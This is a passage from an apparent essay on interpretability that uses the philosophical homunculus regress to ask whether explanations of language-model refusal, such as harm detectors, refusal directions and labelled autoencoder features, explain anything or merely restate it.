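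Du Plessis also quotes the philosopher Jonathan Webber on why Freud's theory has trouble explaining self-deception. Freud separated the rational contents of the mind, which a person can become aware of and put into words, from purely mechanical ones. Self-deception fits neither category, because it takes too much intelligence to be purely mechanical, and people can't report that they are doing it, as they could if it were rational in Freud's sense.

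This dilemma has less force for a language model because all of its computation is mechanical. If the model recognises harm, a mechanical process can do something that seems to require intelligence. If it doesn't really recognise anything, premise 1 of the regress is false as stated, and we still have to explain how the model sorts requests much as a person would.

The components that most resemble Freud's censor are the gate features in Gemma 3 27B, which hold back reports about the model's own activations. But they seem to avoid Sartre's objection that a censor must know what it represses in order to select it. In Macar and colleagues' account, the gates suppress these reports by default and almost any large disturbance reduces the gates' activity, so they needn't represent bread to hold back a report about bread.

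### Replacing the censor with a process

Boag (2017), in *On Dreams and Motivation*, also rejects Freud's censor, on logical grounds. For Boag, an explanation is circular unless the cause is logically distinct from the effect. For example, saying that someone wants a drink because they desire one states the same fact twice. We need to know what bodily condition produces the desire. Boag thinks biological drives such as hunger can meet this requirement, because we can describe them without mentioning the behaviour they cause.

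If researchers infer a harm detector only from a model's refusals, using it to explain those refusals is circular. Zhao and colleagues avoided this by measuring harm separately from refusal.

In an earlier paper, *'Real processes' and the explanatory status of repression and inhibition* (2007), Boag defended repression itself against Malcolm Macmillan's claim that the concept is circular and can't refer to a real process. Boag argued that neural inhibition triggered by social factors could account for repression. Inhibition needs no inner agent, and in Claude 3.5 Haiku the features for a known answer inhibit the "can't answer" features in roughly this way.

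Inhibition explains how a part could block something, but not how it blocks the right things. Something still has to trigger the inhibition in response to the social factors in Boag's account, or to the harmful request in a language model.

*Unconscious Emotion and Free-Energy* (2020) sketches how such a trigger might work in people. In its account, the brain constantly predicts its inputs and gives each prediction a weight, called its precision. Suppose becoming aware of an emotion was once traumatic, and the brain reduced the distress by lowering the precision of the interpretation that made the person aware of it. A similar bodily feeling might later trigger the same response before the person becomes aware of the emotion. No part of the brain would have to examine the emotion and find it unacceptable.

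According to the article, this involves no inner agent, only a mathematically governed process. That reason is too weak by itself, because everything in a language model is mathematically governed, including the processes that still need explaining. The sketch avoids the regress mainly because it replaces a judgement about which emotions are acceptable with a simpler trigger, a learned association with a bodily feeling.

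### Breaking an ability into simpler ones

The standard reply to the regress is to divide an ability among parts that can each do less than the whole. The psychologist Fred Attneave gave a version of this reply in 1961, writing in a passage that Nizami quotes that we get a regress "only if we try to make the homunculus do everything". He thought there could even be one homunculus inside another, as long as each has some functions that the next smaller one lacks.

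Suppose a system performs ten functions. The first homunculus performs all ten, the next one inside it performs nine, and so on down to the tenth, which performs one and leaves nothing for an eleventh. The series ends because each homunculus has at least one whole function fewer than the last. If each did half as much work as the one before, the workload would shrink but never reach zero.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett developed the idea in the 1970s, using the example of a programmer who wants a computer to understand questions in English. Gessell and De Brigard (2018) quote his description in *The Discontinuity of Levels in Cognitive Science*. The programmer first divides the task among intelligent subsystems, such as evaluators and rememberers, then divides each of these into less clever ones. Eventually the subsystems only add, subtract or pick the larger of two numbers, which a machine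 can do. Dennett called this process discharging the homunculi.

The philosopher William Lycan defended a similar view. Figdor derives three conditions from this tradition in *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy*. The parts must have different abilities from the whole, those abilities must be simpler, and the division must continue until the parts need no intelligence.

A circuit might pick out a dangerous combination even though none of its parts represents danger. Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku would write an advertisement for bleach or for ammonia, but not for a mixture of the two. Suppose one part has an activity of 1 when a request mentions bleach, a second has an activity of 1 when it mentions ammonia, and a third becomes active if their total is above 1.5. The total is 1 for either product alone and 2 for both, so the third part becomes active only when the request mentions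 both.

This mechanism is invented, and Haiku's is presumably more complicated. A request asking why nobody should mix the two products would also score 2, so a useful detector needs more parts. But the extra parts could be as simple as the first three.

Nizami thinks Attneave and Dennett both fail. Nizami argues that controllers nested inside one another must all have the same responsibilities, so they can't become simpler, and that neurons can't sit inside other neurons. These objections may work against a literal nest of controllers, but an ability can be divided without one. The bleach and ammonia detectors don't control each other, and each just passes on a number.

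Nizami also objects that Attneave and Dennett try to reduce intentionality, the property of being about something (as a thought can be about poison), to parts that lack it. This objection matters for explaining what it would be for a model to understand harm, but it matters less for explaining which requests a model refuses, because a sum can exceed a threshold on the right requests whether or not it is about anything.

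We already know that a transformer's lowest level consists of additions, multiplications and a few other fixed operations, so nobody has to show that refusal is ultimately mechanical. We still lack a description of the levels between those operations and refusal, where each part has a job that people can understand and that is simpler than the job of the parts above it.

### When the parts don't match the plan

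Gessell and De Brigard report that Dennett later regretted, in a 2017 book, comparing the mind to a committee and its simplest parts to machines. He still thought that the mind ultimately divides into parts that need no intelligence, but he now placed those parts inside neurons. He wrote that neurons themselves are more enterprising than the "obedient clerks" he had imagined. Gessell and De Brigard add evidence that, for example, a neuron can release chemicals that influence a whole network and may carry signals about more than one stimulus at a time.

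They argue that this creates a problem for explaining the mind from the top down. Suppose a network of neurons predicts and checks for some property P. If we divide memory into steps that seem natural to us, such as encoding and retrieval, P may not appear in any of them. Our list of steps and a list of the network's functions could both be accurate without matching. Researchers who design experiments to find an encoder may then misinterpret the activity they measure.

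The complexity of real neurons doesn't affect transformers, because a unit in an MLP applies a fixed function to a weighted sum. But the functions a model learns could still differ from the steps a person would plan. Someone planning a refusal system might include a harm detector, a judge and a writer of apologies, but training doesn't follow that plan. The highest-ranked gate feature in Gemma 3 27B is active before an emphatic "no" in ordinary text, and the heads that avoid correct answers in Haiku may also avoid lists of medical symptoms. Neither function corresponds neatly to a step in the plan.

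Dividing refusal into steps and then looking for a component to match each one is risky, because an experiment can hide a mismatch between those steps and how the model works. For example, comparing harmful and harmless prompts will almost certainly yield a direction that separates them, even in a model with no harm detector.

### Whether repeating an ability is a fallacy

Figdor argues that the homuncular fallacy isn't a fallacy. Scientists often ascribe the same activity to a whole and to its parts, and this doesn't make their explanations worse. A machine lifts boxes partly because its engine has a camshaft that lifts valve covers. A piano string vibrates, and so do its molecules. In an example Figdor takes from the philosopher Elliott Sober, planets rotate partly because the nuclei of their atoms rotate.

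Psychologists and neuroscientists do the same with mental abilities. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's model of learning from rewards describes whole animals as predicting, and they suggested that it might also apply to groups of neurons. Two decades later, other researchers used it to simulate real neural activity. Figdor thinks an explanation that repeats an ability may be incomplete until someone describes how the part exercises it, but that this doesn't make it circular.

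This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the regress proves that a model can't contain a harm detector. A part could have the same ability as the whole model, and finding it would tell researchers where to look next. If they had traced harm recognition to the early MLPs at one token, they would have ruled out most of the network. The part's ability would still need explaining, so premise 4 of the regress is still true, but that doesn't mean the researchers have learned nothing.

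In Figdor's examples, a part's activity contributes to a different activity of the whole, as when a camshaft lifts valve covers in a machine that lifts boxes. A harm detector, however, recognises the same harm in the same request as the model does. A closer comparison would be a machine that lifts boxes because a smaller machine inside it lifts them. That could be true and worth knowing, but it would explain almost nothing about how the boxes are lifted.

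Figdor's own standard for ascribing a mental ability is also hard to meet here. It requires some prior familiarity with the ability and an objective test for when something has it. For rotation, the equations of angular momentum are the test. For simple decisions, Figdor suggests the drift-diffusion model, in which evidence accumulates until it reaches a threshold. The model predicts how decisions become faster and less accurate when people hurry, and researchers have used it to test whether fruit flies decide in a similar way.

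Harm recognition has no such equation. Zhao and colleagues' score depends on prompts that people chose, so those choices help determine what counts as recognising harm. Figdor also cautions that nothing intrinsic to an artificial neural network determines whether what it represents is a psychological process. So even if it is legitimate in principle to say that a part recognises harm, researchers don't yet have the kind of evidence Figdor thinks would justify saying so.

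A researcher could avoid this problem by using the words in a weaker sense. When the neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker objected that it makes no sense to ascribe psychological abilities to parts of a person, Dennett similarly replied that the parts have only partial or approximate versions of those abilities. Figdor objects that this protects the theory from counterexamples, because its defenders can always say that an ability in a part isn't the real one.

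The weaker sense of "detects harm" also weakens the explanation. If the phrase means only that a feature is more active on one set of prompts than on another, Premise 1 attributes very little to the part, so the regress objection is weak. But the explanation then no longer covers requests outside those sets, where we most want to know what the model will do.

### Three tests for each mechanism

Whether an explanation of a component escapes the regress depends on three questions:

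- Is the part's job simpler than the job of the whole?
- Can we state the job without "harm", "refuse" or another word that requires the same judgement?
- Have researchers traced what sets the part's input?

The second question matters because a description can sound simple while its key word leaves the hard part unexplained. "Multiply the harm in the request by 2" is easy arithmetic, but only once the harm has been measured. The third matters because a simple part can depend on a complex one. We can't infer from the simplicity of a fire alarm's bell that nothing else in the building can recognise a fire.

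| Part | Simpler job? | Stated without "harm" or "refuse"? | Input traced? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy suppression head in GPT-2 Small | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Refusal direction in many chat models | Not applicable, since it is a signal | As a vector, yes | In part |
| "Can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku | Yes | Yes, as a default that familiar names turn off | In part |
| Heads that avoid the correct answer in Haiku | Yes | Not yet | No |
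| Gate features in Gemma 3 27B | Yes | Yes, as a push towards "No" that disturbances weaken | In part |
| Harm recognition | Not shown | No | In outline |

The copy suppression account does more than restate the behaviour it explains. In GPT-2, head L10H7 lowers the score of a token that earlier layers predict and that already appears in the text. A short program could apply this rule given the predictions and the text. The rule takes the earlier layers' predictions as given, but it doesn't assume the whole model's ability to predict, because those predictions are cruder than the finished model's and L10H7 helps to correct them. The earlier layers don't need the ability to suppress copies, so how they make their predictions is a separate question. McDougall and colleagues still can't fully explain how strongly the head attends.

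The refusal direction is like the wire between a smoke sensor and a bell. Current in the wire can set off the bell, and cutting the wire silences it, but the wire doesn't recognise smoke. The direction likewise doesn't decide to refuse, so it isn't an inner agent whose decisions need explaining. The objection about regress applies instead to whatever writes along the direction, because the direction depends on other parts to do the recognising.

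The can't-answer features come close to explaining Haiku's behaviour rather than restating it. Their name mentions an inability to answer, but we can describe their effect as raising the scores of tokens that begin certain replies. Features for familiar names turn them off. Familiarity is a simpler property than knowing an answer, so the account can explain some mistakes. Researchers haven't traced how Haiku comes to treat a name as familiar, but that is a separate question from how it decides whether to answer.

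The explanation based on Haiku's attention heads hasn't yet been shown to do more than restate what it was meant to explain. The heads appear simple only because they rely on the "harm detection" and "refuse and redirect" features, and Anthropic didn't trace the inputs to those features.

Separating the recognition of harm from refusal makes some progress against the regress. In Premise 1, one part both recognises harm and blocks the reply, but Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that these are different steps. Blocking seems fairly easy to explain in simple terms, even if researchers disagree about the components. A signal enters the residual stream, and later layers turn it into a higher score for a token such as "I". Researchers haven't explained in such terms how the model recognises harm.

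Lindsey and colleagues have begun to break the recognition of harmful requests into simpler parts. They found features for particular dangers that feed more general features for harmful requests. The features for particular dangers have more specialised jobs, which fits Lycan's idea of a team whose members are more specialised and less talented than the whole. But a feature for backdoors in computer security still has to respond to many kinds of text, and its own input needs explaining. The general features also have to cover requests that don't fit any familiar danger.

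Mistaken refusals could help researchers find the simpler operations. Llama 3 refused to name the easiest way to sever one's employment with a company. The request is harmless, so the word "sever" may have pushed the model towards refusing. If replacing it with "end" changes the reply, and similar replacements work in other sentences, researchers have found a crude cue that they can describe without mentioning harm. They would still have to check whether the cue acts through the harm signal or reaches the refusal signal by another path.

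There may be no short list of such cues. Suppose a model has 1,000 of them, each adding 0.01 to a score, and it refuses if the score is above 5. A request with 600 active cues scores 6, so the model refuses, and it would still refuse if any one cue were removed. No part of this model recognises harm, so its ability to do so is explained entirely by parts that lack that ability. But a list of all 600 cues would be hard to understand, and might not be much better than a complete trace of the computation.

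The model's standard for harm also comes partly from people. They chose the example conversations and preferences used in post-training, so their judgements helped determine which requests the model refuses. Appealing to their judgements doesn't restart the regress, because those people aren't parts of the model. It explains where the standard came from, but not how the trained model applies it to a new request.

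### Who supplies the labels

Another form of the problem arises when researchers name a feature, usually by looking for what the texts that activate it have in common. If someone reads twenty such texts and calls the feature "harmful requests", that person had to recognise harm to choose the name. An explanation that then cites the "harmful requests" feature relies on the person's ability to recognise harm and doesn't explain how the model recognises it.

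If we have only the feature's label, we must judge for ourselves whether a new request is harmful before we can predict the feature's activity on it. We might predict the activity correctly every time and still be no closer to knowing how the model computes the feature.

An autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features or more, so researchers often ask another language model to write the labels. That model also has to recognise harm. If we explained its ability by citing its own labelled features, we would need a third model or a person to label those. We can stop adding labellers when someone describes what activates a feature in terms that a simple program could check, as McDougall and colleagues did for L10H7.

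Researchers usually score an automatic label by testing whether a model can use it to predict where the feature is active. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) asked whether a high score shows that the network has learned something. They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on those of the same models with random weights. The models with random weights can't write a sentence, so they have no ability to refuse.

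In one randomised version, the researchers replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In another, they randomised everything except the trained vectors for reading tokens in and predicting them. A third version was the model before training. As a control, they replaced each token's vector in the trained model with fresh random noise, so the same token had a different vector every time it appeared.

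For each autoencoder, the researchers sampled 100 features and had Llama 3.1 70B, a much larger model, explain each one. In the main test, called fuzzing, they marked tokens in example texts, some where the feature was active and some where it was not. Llama had to use the explanation to tell which marks were correct. The score, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen correctly marked example ranks above a randomly chosen incorrectly marked one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

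In many settings, features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. Common measures of how well an autoencoder rebuilds the activations were also often similar for trained and random networks.

One likely reason is that a random network still receives a different vector for each token, and its layers preserve much of that difference. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature that is active on the word "poison". The label "mentions of poison" would be accurate and could score highly, even though the network hasn't learned anything about poison. The score measures how well the label matches the feature's activity, not whether the network learned to compute the feature or uses it.

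Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random networks when they measured how widely a feature's activity was spread over different tokens. They used entropy, which is 0 bits if a feature is active on only one token and 3 bits if its activity is spread equally over eight. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if features there respond to more abstract properties. In random networks, features mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens and didn't become more complex with depth.

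They conclude that a high average score for the labels isn't enough to show that an autoencoder has found what a network learned to compute. They don't claim that autoencoders fail to find learned features in trained models, and they mention earlier work in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. They tested only the Pythia family, and the gap between trained and random networks was larger in the smaller models.

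Studies of refusal often have better evidence for their features than a label score, because researchers also change the features and observe the replies. This is evidence about how a feature affects the answer, but it doesn't establish whether harm or something simpler activates the feature.

Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing results with random networks, which would be a useful check on features for harm. Researchers could train the same kind of autoencoder on a randomised copy of the chat model and look for features that would be labelled "harmful requests". If they find some with scores close to those from the trained model, the label may reflect little more than the words in the prompts. If only the trained model has such features, training probably matters, but researchers would still have to find out which properties of a request activate them.
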